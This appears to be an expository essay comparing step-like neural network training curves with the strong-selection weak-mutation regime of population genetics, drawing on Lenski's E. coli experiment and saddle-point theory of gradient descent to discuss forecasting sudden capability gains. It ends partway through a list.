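# Do Plateau-and-Jump Training Curves Fit the Strong-Selection Weak-Mutation Picture, and What Follows for Forecasting Sudden Capability Gains?

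## The two pictures and four tests that compare them

Strong selection, weak mutation (SSWM) is a regime in population genetics in which a population stays largely unchanged until a rare useful mutation appears and quickly takes over. Neural networks sometimes show a similar pattern in training, where their error stays level for a long time and then falls quickly. The similarity may be superficial, since many processes produce steps. If the two processes do share a mechanism, that matters for forecasting, because rare mutations appear at random times.

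### Loss, gradient descent and the training curve

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random parameter values and changes them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the loss reflects how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The standard training method is gradient descent. At each step, a computer calculates the gradient, a list of slopes showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

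The starting values are random, and developers usually estimate the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the data (hence "stochastic" gradient descent). A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Running the same training with many seeds shows how much of the outcome depends on chance.

A training curve plots the loss, or a score on some task, against the number of steps. In a curve with a plateau and a jump, the loss might drop during the first few hundred steps, while the network learns crude regularities such as which answers are most common. It might then barely move for the next ten thousand steps, before falling to a small fraction of its value within five hundred steps and leveling off again. In a well-known variant called grokking, a network that has memorized its training examples keeps failing at new ones for a long time, then abruptly starts to get them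 right. How abrupt the change looks depends partly on the plot, since a logarithmic time axis makes late changes look sharper by compressing them.

### Mutation, selection and fixation

A population is a group of organisms that reproduce and compete, such as the bacteria in one flask. Mutations are random changes in the organisms' hereditary material. Selection works through differences in fitness. Franke and Krug (2012), in *Evolutionary accessibility in tunably rugged fitness landscapes*, treat fitness as proportional to the number of offspring an individual leaves. A mutation reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it, and its rise from one carrier to fixation is a sweep. Most useful mutations never reach fixation, because a single carrier can die without offspring however good its mutation is.

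SSWM adds two conditions. Useful mutations must give an advantage large enough for selection to outweigh chance once enough individuals carry them, and they must be so rare that each one dies out or takes over before the next appears. As Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, the wait for a mutation that will reach fixation then takes up most of the time. The sweep is comparatively short and successful lineages do not compete, so average fitness over time looks like a staircase. Izutsu and colleagues add that many theories of adaptation assume this regime, but many experiments with microbes clearly violate it.

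The regime also requires that a population has used up its easy gains. Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, estimate that long standstills and fast transitions stand out clearly only when the ratio of harmful to beneficial mutations is at least the population size. When a large share of mutations are beneficial, they expect rapid change with no standstill.

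### Punctuated equilibrium is a separate claim

Writers on AI often use a more famous term, punctuated equilibrium, for step-like progress. The paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed it in 1972 to explain why species in the fossil record persist almost unchanged for very long periods and are then replaced by new ones in a geological instant. Their claim is about the origin of species, whereas SSWM describes the spread of single mutations within one population, where no new species need arise. Gould and Eldredge also had in mind bursts of ordinary mutations in quick succession. The traditional explanation for these bursts, as Bakhtin and colleagues recount it, combines chance effects in very small populations with changes in the environment. An SSWM step needs only one mutation and no environmental change.

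A bacterial experiment helped blur the difference. In 1996 Scientific American's *Score One for Punk Eek* presented work by Richard Lenski's group on *E. coli* as support for Eldredge and Gould's theory of punctuated equilibrium. Average cell size had hardly changed for a few hundred generations, then rose by almost 30 percent, paused, and rose again. Lenski's group attributed the surges to rare beneficial mutations sweeping through the population, which is the SSWM account. Eldredge cautioned that punctuated equilibrium was meant for multicellular, sexually reproducing animals and that bacterial evolution works quite differently.

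Writing on AI uses the phrase "punctuated equilibrium" even more loosely. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies it to eras of the whole field, and cites as evidence a composite benchmark index that grew by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 16 afterwards. The index rose steadily in both periods, with no plateau, so it is not evidence for SSWM. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) more usefully distinguishes the tempo of a change from the process behind it, and forecasts of sudden gains depend on the process.

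### Why forecasters care

If jumps in training were like fixation events, nobody could predict their timing closely, even with a perfect understanding of the system. Udomchatpitak and Schweinsberg (2024), in *The Accumulation of Beneficial Mutations and Convergence to a Poisson Process*, prove for a standard model that when beneficial mutations are rare enough, the waits between successive takeovers approach an exponential distribution as the population grows. Exponential waits are memoryless, meaning the expected time remaining does not depend on the time already spent. Suppose such a wait averages 10,000 training steps. After 10,000 steps without a jump, the expected remainder is still 10,000, and a central 95 percent forecast runs from about 250 to about 37,000 further steps. Data from other runs would improve the estimate of the average but leave that range almost as wide. Forecasting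 is much more promising if something inside the network is already growing during the plateau, because measuring it could give warning of the jump.

How much a jump matters depends on whether it occurs in overall progress or in a single skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that large discontinuities are rare in domains that people optimize heavily. When subproblems complement each other, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks, and when they can substitute for each other, many partly independent contributions average out. A large enough paradigm shift could be an exception. The argument also concerns overall progress, and smooth overall progress is of little help in predicting when models will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

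A staircase pattern also doesn't show whether advances can be forecast. In catalog records of about 1.74 million electronic components, M'Hamdi and Jeong found that 77.8 percent of episodes of substantial advance, across 29 capabilities, lasted a single observed year. They then extended the analysis to 204 capabilities and gave their forecasting models twenty extra indicators about the surrounding products. The models predicted the next advance no better with these indicators than from the history of the frontier alone. This could mean that advances arrive by chance, or that the indicators missed the relevant causes. The indicators did not directly cover sales quantities or what an improvement was worth to buyers.

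### Earlier comparisons

Nobody seems to have tested plateau-and-jump training curves against SSWM directly, so this comparison draws on separate literatures. Some works come close. *Modeling the Evolution of Retina Neural Network* (2020) reports abrupt improvements at irregular intervals and likens them to punctuated equilibrium, but its networks evolved by random mutation and selection, without gradient descent. In the forum thread *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant paired grokking with punctuated equilibrium. Another replied that the mechanisms differ, because bursts in evolution come from a changing task, and that the parallel amounts to "Sometimes things change faster than others". The objection that the parallel predicts little is fair, but the reply's account of evolution is too narrow, because the model of Bakhtin and colleagues produces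 standstills and bursts on a fitness landscape that never changes.

The closest mathematical link comes from *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023). The paper starts from population-genetic assumptions of strong selection and few mutations, and defines a class of search algorithms that try random changes to a network, judge each on its own and keep the best. As the number of random trials per step goes to infinity, with very small steps and a nonzero gradient, the result converges on average to the gradient-descent step. This limit is awkward for the SSWM comparison because, with unlimited trials, the best small step turns up every time, which removes the wait for rare improvements.

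*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) reaches a similar equivalence for a single network by making the mutations very small, but beneficial mutations are not rare in this case either. Wherever the gradient is not zero, about half of all tiny random changes lower the loss, because every direction that raises it has an opposite that lowers it. Gradient descent looks closer to what Franke and Krug call the greedy regime, in which mutations are so plentiful that every single-mutation variant appears in each generation. The population always moves to the fittest variant, so its path is deterministic. The comparison with SSWM is more plausible where the gradient nearly vanishes, as it does near the saddle points that theorists connect with plateaus.

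### Four tests

Four questions can separate a fixation-like process from others that draw the same curve.

1. Arrival: does an improvement wait for something new, or grow from something already present?
2. Order: do improvements come one at a time?
3. Timing: are the waits random and memoryless?
4. Independence: does one improvement change the odds or the value of the next?

Arrival matters most for early warning. Biologists distinguish new mutations from standing variation, meaning useful variants already present at low frequency. A variant carried by one organism in a million needs about twenty doublings to make up half the population, and through the first thirteen it stays below 1 percent, too rare to move the average much. Average fitness therefore looks flat whether the variant is absent or has already completed most of those doublings. In a network, the counterpart of a growing variant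 is a hidden progress measure, a quantity computed from the network's internals or outputs that moves steadily while the headline score stays flat. Finding one counts against SSWM. There is some reason to expect one, because gradient descent does not try changes blindly. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection but reports the objection that the gradient biases its variation.

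On order, even the bacteria can depart from the SSWM picture. When several beneficial mutations spread at once in an asexual population, their carriers compete, which biologists call clonal interference. Izutsu and colleagues simulated flasks that reach 500 million cells a day under two mutation rates. A new beneficial mutation arises about once in 200 days at the rate they chose to represent SSWM, but about 850 arise every day at the rate estimated from Lenski's long-running experiment, the source of the 1996 staircase. In one well-studied population from that experiment, five beneficial mutations contributed to the first three sweeps. Visible steps can thus conceal overlapping changes, and a network that acquires many skills at once might show no steps at all.

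The timing test requires repeated runs. If the jump in each run ends a single memoryless wait, the standard deviation of the jump times across seeds equals their mean, so the ratio of the two (the coefficient of variation) is 1. If the jumps instead arrive at step 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 500, the ratio is 0.05, and a forecaster can predict the jump time closely despite some randomness. Passing the timing test does not guarantee passing the order test. The proof by Udomchatpitak and Schweinsberg covers cases in which several beneficial mutations sometimes compete, because the extra ones die out before they become numerous.

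Memory can also make a new record less likely the longer the wait has lasted. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined more than 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including 385 AI tasks, and counted the attempts between successive records. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for another. A memoryless process with a constant rate would not show this correlation, but a mixture of memoryless tasks with different rates would, because the slow tasks account for most of the long waits. The correlation alone therefore does not prove that any single task has memory. Repeating one training run with many seeds largely avoids this problem.

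The simplest forecasts assume independence, which the definition of SSWM does not require. In the model of Udomchatpitak and Schweinsberg, the supply of mutations never runs out and each one multiplies fitness by the same factor, so the average wait stays constant. Real mutations interact. Franke and Krug cite five changes in one bacterial gene that together raise resistance to an antibiotic by a factor of about 100,000, and they ask whether such a combination could arise one change at a time. Interactions can speed up progress, as when one mutation makes others useful, but progress slows as useful mutations run out. Bakhtin and colleagues work through a case in which a population near a fitness peak needs a fixed set of mutations, in any order, so each success leaves fewer to find. If ten remain, the last wait is on average ten times as long as the first and accounts for about a third of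 the total. Each wait is still memoryless, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the early pace would expect the population to reach the peak far too soon.

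## Strong selection and weak mutation in biology: theory and bacterial experiments

The timing of SSWM evolution depends on the population size N, the probability U_b that a newborn carries a new beneficial mutation, and the selection coefficient s, which is a mutant's relative reproductive advantage over the current type. If s is 0.05, mutants leave 5 percent more offspring on average.

### The wait and the sweep

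Suppose each carrier of a new beneficial mutation leaves a Poisson-distributed number of offspring with mean 1 + s, and let p be the probability that a single carrier's line never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all the carrier's offspring do, so 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p). For small s, expanding the exponential gives p ≈ 2s, so a mutation with a 5 percent advantage survives about one time in ten. Wilke credits this approximation to J. B. S. Haldane (1927) and Motoo Kimura (1964) in *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks*. The factor of 2 depends on how much family sizes vary. In the model of Bakhtin and colleagues, where each birth comes with one death, p is about s.

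In each generation, N·U_b new beneficial mutants appear, and a fraction 2s of them survive. The mean wait for a mutation that will take over is therefore 1/(2·N·U_b·s) generations.

Once carriers of the mutation are numerous enough for chance to matter little, their fraction x of the population follows the logistic equation dx/dt = s·x(1−x), which also describes learning in some simple neural networks. Growth is slow at first because there are few carriers, and slow at the end because few non-carriers remain to displace. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of e^s per generation. It must rise from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N², so the sweep takes about (2/s)·ln N generations.

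SSWM requires the wait to be much longer than the sweep. The sweep time divided by the wait is 4·N·U_b·ln N (s cancels out), so N·U_b·ln N must be much less than 1. Selection must also be strong relative to chance, which Franke and Krug express as N·s being much greater than 1. The table applies these formulas to a population of one million with s = 0.05, so N·s is 50,000.

| | U_b = 10⁻⁹ | U_b = 10⁻⁶ |
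|---|---|---|
| New beneficial mutants per generation | 0.001 | 1 |
| Mean wait for one that survives | 10,000 generations | 10 generations |
| Length of an undisturbed sweep | about 550 generations | about 550 generations |
| N·U_b·ln N | 0.014 | 14 |

At the lower mutation rate, fitness rises in steps. At the higher rate, about 55 further mutations would survive early loss during a single sweep. Most of them then lose to competing mutations, so the 10-generation wait is no longer the time between sweeps.

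Even an SSWM jump starts before it is easy to see. In the first example, carriers spend about 184 generations below 1 percent of the population, 184 between 1 and 99 percent, and 184 above 99 percent. Someone who could count rare carriers would have a couple of hundred generations' notice of the takeover, but no warning before the mutation arises, which takes 10,000 generations on average. The sweep makes the timing only slightly more regular. Carriers reach half the population after 10,276 generations on average, with a standard deviation of about 10,000, so the coefficient of variation is 0.97.

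### Which mutation takes over

The population geneticist John Gillespie worked out the SSWM regime in papers from 1983 and 1984 and a 1991 book. He also asked which mutation takes over the population when several beneficial ones are possible. His "mutational landscape" consists of the variants one mutation away from the current type. A gene 1,000 DNA letters long has 3,000 such variants, because each letter can change into three others. If the gene already works well, only a few of these variants are better.

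Suppose these better neighbors are equally likely to arise. Each one's chance of survival is proportional to its selection coefficient, so if three of them have advantages of 1, 3 and 6 percent, their chances of being the next to take over are 10, 30 and 60 percent. After a takeover, the population has a new set of neighbors and the process repeats. The average wait for the next takeover depends on the combined advantage of the better neighbors then available, so it can change each time.

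Nobody knows the fitness of all the neighbors of a real gene. Gillespie avoided this problem with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many common distributions, the gaps between the few best values follow nearly the same pattern. On average, the gap between the best and the second best is twice the gap between the second and the third.

In 2002 Allen Orr extended this approach, assuming that fitness values are independent draws from a distribution without an unusually heavy tail. He showed that a population whose current type ranks i-th in fitness among its neighbors jumps on average to rank (i + 2)/4, so from tenth place to third. It moves to the best of the nine available improvements only about 31 percent of the time, whereas a population in the greedy regime would always do so. Both the direction and the timing of an SSWM step are thus uncertain.

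Gillespie also thought that a change in the environment could end a standstill. If proteins changed at a constant random rate, the variance in the number of changes across lineages would equal the mean. The variance in real proteins was larger, which suggested to Gillespie that changes came in bursts. He proposed that a change in the environment makes several mutations beneficial, the population acquires them one after another, and evolution then pauses until the environment changes again. During such a pause there may be no beneficial mutation to wait for, in which case a forecaster would learn more from watching the environment than from counting the generations since the last burst.

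### Standstills near saddle points

Bakhtin and colleagues describe the same process geometrically. They represent a population by the fraction of its members that belong to each type. These fractions stop changing when all members belong to one type. If a few individuals of another type then appear, their number initially grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the difference between the two fitness values. The resting point is therefore a saddle, stable against less fit types and unstable against fitter ones. A sweep takes the population along a straight line from one saddle to the next, at the pace given by the logistic equation.

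The population stays at the saddle because the fitter type is absent until a mutation creates it. A small positive fraction of that type would tend to grow immediately. The theorem of Bakhtin and colleagues also shows that chance determines when a sweep begins but has little effect on how it proceeds. A type with a single member can easily die out, but once its numbers pass a modest threshold, a large population follows the deterministic curve very closely.

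The model requires two conditions. Let λ be the rate of each particular mutation, k the number of available beneficial mutations, and L the number of harmful ones.

- The supply of beneficial mutations, λ·k·N, must be much smaller than s/ln N, so that a sweep normally ends before another beneficial mutation occurs.
- The harmful mutation rate per individual, λ·L, must also be much smaller than s/ln N, so that harmful mutants remain a negligible fraction of the population during a sweep.

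The first condition is stricter than N·U_b·ln N ≪ 1 because it includes every beneficial mutation, even the many that soon die out. In the example with U_b = 10⁻⁹, the supply is 0.001 per generation and s/ln N is about 0.0036, so the margin is less than a factor of four. Harmful overlaps are rarer than this margin suggests, however, because nine in ten new mutants disappear early.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that most natural populations meet these conditions. For a typical animal, they assume a population of 100,000 and about ten million sites in the genome that code for protein building blocks. Each site can change in 19 ways, which gives 190 million possible mutations. If half of these are harmful, the punctuated regime requires that fewer than about 1,000 be beneficial, a limit they consider realistic. They also argue that a population rarely runs out of beneficial mutations. With so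 many mutations possible, a genotype is unlikely to be fitter than all its neighbors, and in mathematical studies of random landscapes, saddles far outnumber peaks.

They list exceptions that they expect to be temporary, including stress that raises the mutation rate, sudden changes in the landscape, and local blooms of microbes. But laboratory bacteria in fresh medium bloom every day, so the best-studied evolving populations may be among the exceptions.

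In a simulation by Wilke, whether fitness rose in steps depended sharply on the supply of useful mutations. Wilke built a landscape in which every viable sequence reproduces at the same rate and only its robustness to mutation can improve. A population of 10,000 sequences has to find successively more robust regions of the landscape. When reaching the next region took three specific mutations at once, average fitness rose in discrete jumps between long flat stretches. When it took two, the population went straight to the best region without visible steps. At the mutation rate Wilke used, requiring two mutations instead of three makes the discovery of the first new region about a hundred times as frequent. The underlying process was the same in both runs, so a curve without steps does not rule out a search through random mutation.

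### The staircase in Lenski's experiment

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment provides the best-known bacterial evidence. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes its design. In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* that were identical except for a harmless marker. Every day, a researcher moves 1 percent of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Glucose limits their growth, and each population swings between about 5 million and 500 million cells. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, so researchers can later revive the cells and compare them with their descendants. The project's website, The LTEE, reports that the populations have reached 80,500 generations.

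The design removes two alternative explanations for steps. Each population grew from a single cell, so it began without standing variation. Conditions also stay constant, which rules out the kind of bursts Gillespie attributed to environmental change.

In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski published the step-like pattern in cell size that Scientific American presented as support for punctuated equilibrium. They sampled one population every 100 generations for 3,000 generations and found that a step function fitted average cell size better than a smooth curve. Measurements 500 generations apart would have missed most of the flat stretches. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) reported that fitness also rose in an almost step-like way for the first few thousand generations,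 then more gradually over the following tens of thousands.

### Clonal interference beneath the steps

The 2013 primer *Can You Sequence Ecology?* uses the word "gospel" for the view that beneficial mutations are so rare that a population must wait a long time for one good enough to survive. The supply of mutations in Lenski's flasks contradicts this view. Izutsu and colleagues estimate that about 850 new beneficial mutations arise each day, or roughly 130 per generation. Multiplying this by ln N, which is about 17, gives around 2,200, whereas SSWM requires the product to be far below 1. Even if only one in a hundred of these mutations mattered, the product would still be about 22. Lenski's group had expected the low glucose level to keep populations small enough to reduce clonal interference. According to Blount, it reduced the interference but did not eliminate it.

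In 1998 Philip Gerrish and Lenski developed the theory of clonal interference, which arises because asexual organisms cannot combine beneficial mutations from different cells in one descendant. A beneficial mutation that has survived its first generations can still be displaced by a better one. As the population or the mutation rate grows, any given beneficial mutation becomes less likely to take over, and those that do tend to have larger effects. Adaptation still speeds up, but by less and less. Gerrish and Lenski also predicted that takeovers would look like rare, separate events however often beneficial mutations arose. If so, a stepwise rise in fitness is weak evidence for SSWM, because competition among many mutations can produce one too.

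Genetic data later showed the competition directly. Maddamsetti and colleagues followed 42 mutations in one of the twelve populations through 40 frozen samples covering 20,000 generations. Twenty-five of the mutations reached or nearly reached fixation, and 17 died out after becoming common enough to detect. One lineage, with a mutation in the gene *fabR*, rose during the first 1,000 generations and collapsed over the next 500. Five more lineages rose and fell between generations 1,000 and 2,500. Three of these carried different mutations in the same gene, *pykF*, and all lost to a lineage with another *pykF* mutation. These figures understate the competition, because the method missed mutations that stayed rare and some kinds of mutation altogether.

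The population also fails the order test in a less obvious way. Some sweeps began inside others, as when a mutation in *spoT* started to spread before one in *topA* had fixed. Groups of mutations also rose together, including a set of four from about generation 3,000. Maddamsetti and colleagues give an example of how separate events can produce such a group. A mutation with a 5 percent advantage has about 100 carriers after 132 generations, and one of them then gains a second mutation with the same advantage. Within another 264 generations, cells with both mutations outnumber those with only the first by about a hundred to one. In samples taken 500 generations apart, the two mutations seem to arrive together, so a single visible step can consist of several improvements.

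The arrival test gives a mixed result. Every variant in the experiment began as a new mutation, as SSWM requires. But the method Maddamsetti and colleagues used could reliably detect a mutation only after it had become at least 50,000 times as common as when it arose. By their growth figures, this takes about 155 generations for a mutation with a 10 percent advantage and about 1,550 for one with a 1 percent advantage. Visible changes in the early population came only a few hundred generations apart, so the next mutation to take over was often already spreading while fitness looked flat. A sensitive enough count of rare variants could therefore have given some warning, although clonal interference would make many of the warnings false.

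The pattern extends to other flasks and well past 20,000 generations. In 2017 Benjamin Good and colleagues published genetic sequences from all twelve populations, sampled every 500 generations through generation 60,000. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reanalyzes these data and reports prominent clonal interference in nine of the twelve populations. In some populations, separate branches coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while new mutations continued to reach fixation within each branch. Competition between mutations alone would normally eliminate one branch much sooner. More likely, each branch has an ecological advantage when it is rare, perhaps because it feeds on waste from the other.

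Maddamsetti and colleagues mixed bacteria from two branches of their population in different starting proportions and confirmed that a mutant's advantage depended on how common it was. The SSWM formulas instead treat this advantage, s, as fixed during a sweep. The branches had coexisted for more than 6,000 generations, until one gained enough further mutations to drive the other extinct.

*Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* also reports widespread clonal interference, with genetic change continuing steadily while fitness gains slowed. In the simulations of *Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model*, fewer mutations fix together as a population approaches a fixed optimum, until most fix one at a time. This suggests that SSWM might still apply near an optimum, which fits the requirement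 that a population must have used up its easy gains. But when the average effect of a mutation is small, the shift to single fixations can take many thousands of generations, longer than most laboratory experiments last.

### The long wait for citrate

One improvement in Lenski's experiment took an exceptionally long time. The medium contains about twelve times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules, but *E. coli* cannot take up citrate as food when oxygen is present. A cell that gained this ability would have a large food supply to itself. No population gained it for more than 30,000 generations, although Blount reports that every typical single-letter mutation had occurred many times in each.

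In January 2003 one culture became unusually cloudy, a sign that it contained far more cells than before. Earlier cloudy cultures had all been contaminated, so the laboratory discarded this one and restarted the population from its sample frozen at generation 33,000. Twenty days later the new culture became cloudy too, and tests showed that its bacteria were *E. coli* growing on citrate. Because the laboratory freezes samples every 75 days, the original culture had probably taken about as long to become cloudy after the sample was frozen. This similar timing makes sense if the jump came from variants already in the frozen sample.

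Blount and colleagues then tested 1,280 clones from older samples and found no citrate users up to generation 31,000. The ability was present in about 0.5 percent of cells at generation 31,500, in 15 and 19 percent in the next two samples, and in only 1.1 percent at generation 33,000. The earliest users grew very poorly on citrate, and the researchers suspect that a competitor with a better mutation for growth on glucose nearly displaced them. Further mutations then improved citrate use, and the population began to expand at about generation 33,100. The ability had existed for at least 1,600 generations before it visibly changed the culture. Testing for it directly would have given early warning, but the fall from 19 to 1.1 percent could easily have suggested that the ability was dying out.

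Blount and colleagues tested two explanations for why the ability had taken so long to appear. It might have needed a single extremely rare mutation that was equally likely at any time, or earlier mutations might have made the final one possible or more likely. The team revived bacteria from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again, much as AI researchers can restart a training run from a saved checkpoint. If the first explanation were true, bacteria from every generation would be equally likely to gain the ability.

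| Replay method | Scale | New citrate users | Generations they came from | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 populations | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 | 0.0085 |
| Citrate plates for 59 days | 340 plates | 5 | 32,000 to 32,500 | 0.0007 |
| Citrate plates for 45 days | 2,800 plates | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 | 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability that the successes would come from such late generations if every generation had the same potential. The combined probability across the three experiments was below 0.0001. The largest experiment gave the weakest result, mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 succeeded twice. Even so, no bacteria from before generation 20,000 gained the ability in any replay.

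Blount and colleagues also measured mutation rates. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, which puts the ancestral rate of mutation to citrate use below about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. The rate was about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ in later bacteria that had already produced citrate users in a replay. This estimate rests on two successes in 280 cultures, so the replays are better evidence that the potential to evolve citrate use had increased. The mutation rate at an unrelated gene was the same in both groups, which rules out a general rise in mutation.

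Genome sequencing showed that the decisive change was a duplication of a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of a silent gene for importing citrate next to a genetic switch that is active in the presence of oxygen. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, this duplication alone allows only very weak growth on citrate. One more mutation, which turns on a second transport gene, is enough for full use. Yet this short route seems to have been inaccessible without earlier mutations. Blount concludes that at least two mutations made it accessible.

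The citrate case therefore fails the independence test, because earlier changes altered the odds of a later one. Maddamsetti and colleagues note that beneficial mutations in the experiment generally add less fitness to bacteria that have already improved, though some pairs reinforce each other. These diminishing returns help explain why fitness gains slow down. Citrate users spread but did not reach fixation, because a small minority of cells that could not use citrate survived by competing better for glucose.

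### How random the waits were

The twelve populations resemble repeated training runs with different seeds, and the result of the timing test depends on what one measures. Blount reports that fitness rose quickly and then more slowly in all twelve, with only small differences between them. At least three genes acquired mutations in every population. Hundreds of beneficial mutations arose each day, so chance largely averaged out, and data from a few populations would have predicted the fitness of the others fairly well. Under SSWM, long random waits between a few large steps would have made the populations diverge much more during the early generations.

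Citrate use was far less predictable. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that it had still evolved in only one of the twelve populations after 30 years. All twelve had the same founder and the same food, so good forecasts of overall fitness would have been little help in predicting this ability.

The replays allow a rough estimate of how long citrate use would take to evolve once a population had the right earlier mutations. At the rate Blount measured in such bacteria, a flask that produces about 500 million new cells a day would generate a citrate user about once in 3,000 days, or 20,000 generations. Given the uncertainty in that rate, the wait could be anywhere from about 800 to 25,000 days. Citrate use evolved in four of the 60 replay populations that started from generation 20,000 or later. Each was followed for about 3,700 generations,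 which implies about one success per 55,000 generations, a slower but broadly compatible rate. Knowing that a population had the earlier mutations would therefore have improved a forecast without providing a useful date.

The total wait for citrate use was probably not memoryless, because it had several stages. If an ability needs several changes in a fixed order, each after its own memoryless wait, the total wait varies less, relative to its average, than a single memoryless wait. If the stages have equal average waits, the coefficient of variation is 0.71 for two stages and 0.58 for three. The chance of success soon also rises over time, because an older population is more likely to have completed the early stages. The single success with citrate is too little data to measure this variation.

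The replays also began only from the one population that succeeded, so they cannot show how often a typical population gains the same potential. Blount and colleagues checked the other eleven populations for hidden citrate users, mostly in samples from generation 41,500, and found none among more than 3,500 clones.

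## The theory of gradient descent: plateaus near saddle points

Under SSWM, a plateau lasts until a useful mutation appears. Networks trained by gradient descent can also improve in jumps, but in the simplest cases that theorists have solved, the improvement grows from the start of training and is too small to affect the loss noticeably for most of the plateau.

### A sweep without a mutation

The smallest network that behaves this way has two weights. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, and training should make the output σ times the input. Let a = w₁w₂ be the strength of this feature, meaning how much of the target relationship the network has learned. If the inputs have variance 1, the loss is ½(σ − a)². Theorists usually study gradient descent with extremely small steps, called gradient flow, under which the weights change at the rates

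dw₁/dt = w₂(σ − a) and dw₂/dt = w₁(σ − a).

If both weights are zero, neither moves, even though the loss is far from its minimum. For positive σ this is a saddle point, because the loss falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Slightly away from the saddle, each weight moves at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so small weights grow slowly and larger ones faster. Weights that start equal stay equal, and the strength then obeys

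da/dt = 2a(σ − a).

For the fraction x = a/σ, this becomes dx/dt = 2σ·x(1 − x), the logistic equation of a sweep with 2σ in place of the selection coefficient. The starting fraction a₀/σ replaces 1/N, a single mutant's share of the population.

The feature reaches half its final strength at time (1/2σ)·ln(σ/a₀), approximately. The table gives these times for a starting strength of a₀ = 10⁻⁶. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so one unit is 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

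| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 1 percent of final strength | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Time to reach half of final strength | 6.9 | 13.1 |
| Duration of the rise from 10 to 90 percent | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The feature takes about two thirds of the time to half strength to reach 1 percent, and by then the loss has fallen by only 2 percent. The plateau is therefore the early part of the sweep, as it is when selection acts on standing variation. On a logarithmic scale, the strength would rise in a straight line from the start. The result of the arrival test is clear for this network, because the improvement grows from something already present.

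The equation comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, in which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied linear networks with many inputs and outputs. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with its own σ. From special starting weights, the patterns do not interact and each follows the logistic equation. They also simulated training from ordinary small random weights, using 32 input examples with 1,000 target output values each. The formula still described the learning curves reasonably well, even for a network with a mildly nonlinear hidden layer. They cautioned that its success with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

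### From one jump to a staircase

If a network has to learn both features in the table, its loss starts at 0.625 and drops to about 0.13 by time 8, as it learns the stronger feature. The loss changes little until about time 10, then falls almost to zero by time 16. The two features' growth overlaps, even though the curve looks like two sweeps in succession. When the stronger feature is at half strength, the weaker one has already grown a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻³.

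Such a network fails the order test, although its visible improvements come one at a time. Unlike Lenski's bacteria, it has no clonal interference, because the two features' contributions add up and the network can keep both. If σ were 1 for one feature and 0.9 for the other, they would reach half strength at times 6.9 and 7.6, and the two improvements would merge into a single drop in the loss.

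### Saddles that come from smaller networks

Larger networks have many saddle points. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains where they come from and why training passes close to them. The theory covers several kinds of network, whose "units" can be neurons, attention heads (which let language models relate different parts of a text) or similar components.

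The argument begins with a small network at a point where its gradient is zero. For many kinds of unit, adding one whose incoming and outgoing weights are zero leaves the network's function unchanged and its gradient at zero. Copying an existing unit and dividing its output between the two copies has the same effect. The best solution available to a small network is therefore also a point of zero gradient for every larger network of the same design. It is usually a saddle point, because the extra unit could reduce the loss with the right weights.

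Zhang and colleagues then show that gradient flow preserves certain patterns in the weights. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical. In many networks, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. A large network with such a pattern behaves like a smaller one throughout training. Mathematicians call the set of weights that share such a pattern an invariant manifold, because a trajectory that starts in it never leaves. These manifolds connect the saddles. A network that leaves a one-unit saddle along a two-unit manifold ends up at the best two-unit solution, which may be the next saddle.

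Selection has the same property, since a type with no members cannot spread. But a network with random starting weights almost never starts exactly on an invariant manifold. Its units' weights differ at least slightly, and gradient descent can amplify the differences. Networks and populations both leave a saddle through accelerating growth, but only the population has to wait for a mutation to start that growth.

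For stages to appear, something must also keep the trajectory near an invariant manifold. Zhang and colleagues identify two ways in which this happens.

- **Differences between directions, set by the data.** In linear networks, weights grow exponentially, and they grow fastest along the strongest pattern in the data. If the second pattern is half as strong and the weights start at about 0.001, their component along it is still only about 0.03 when the component along the first reaches 1.
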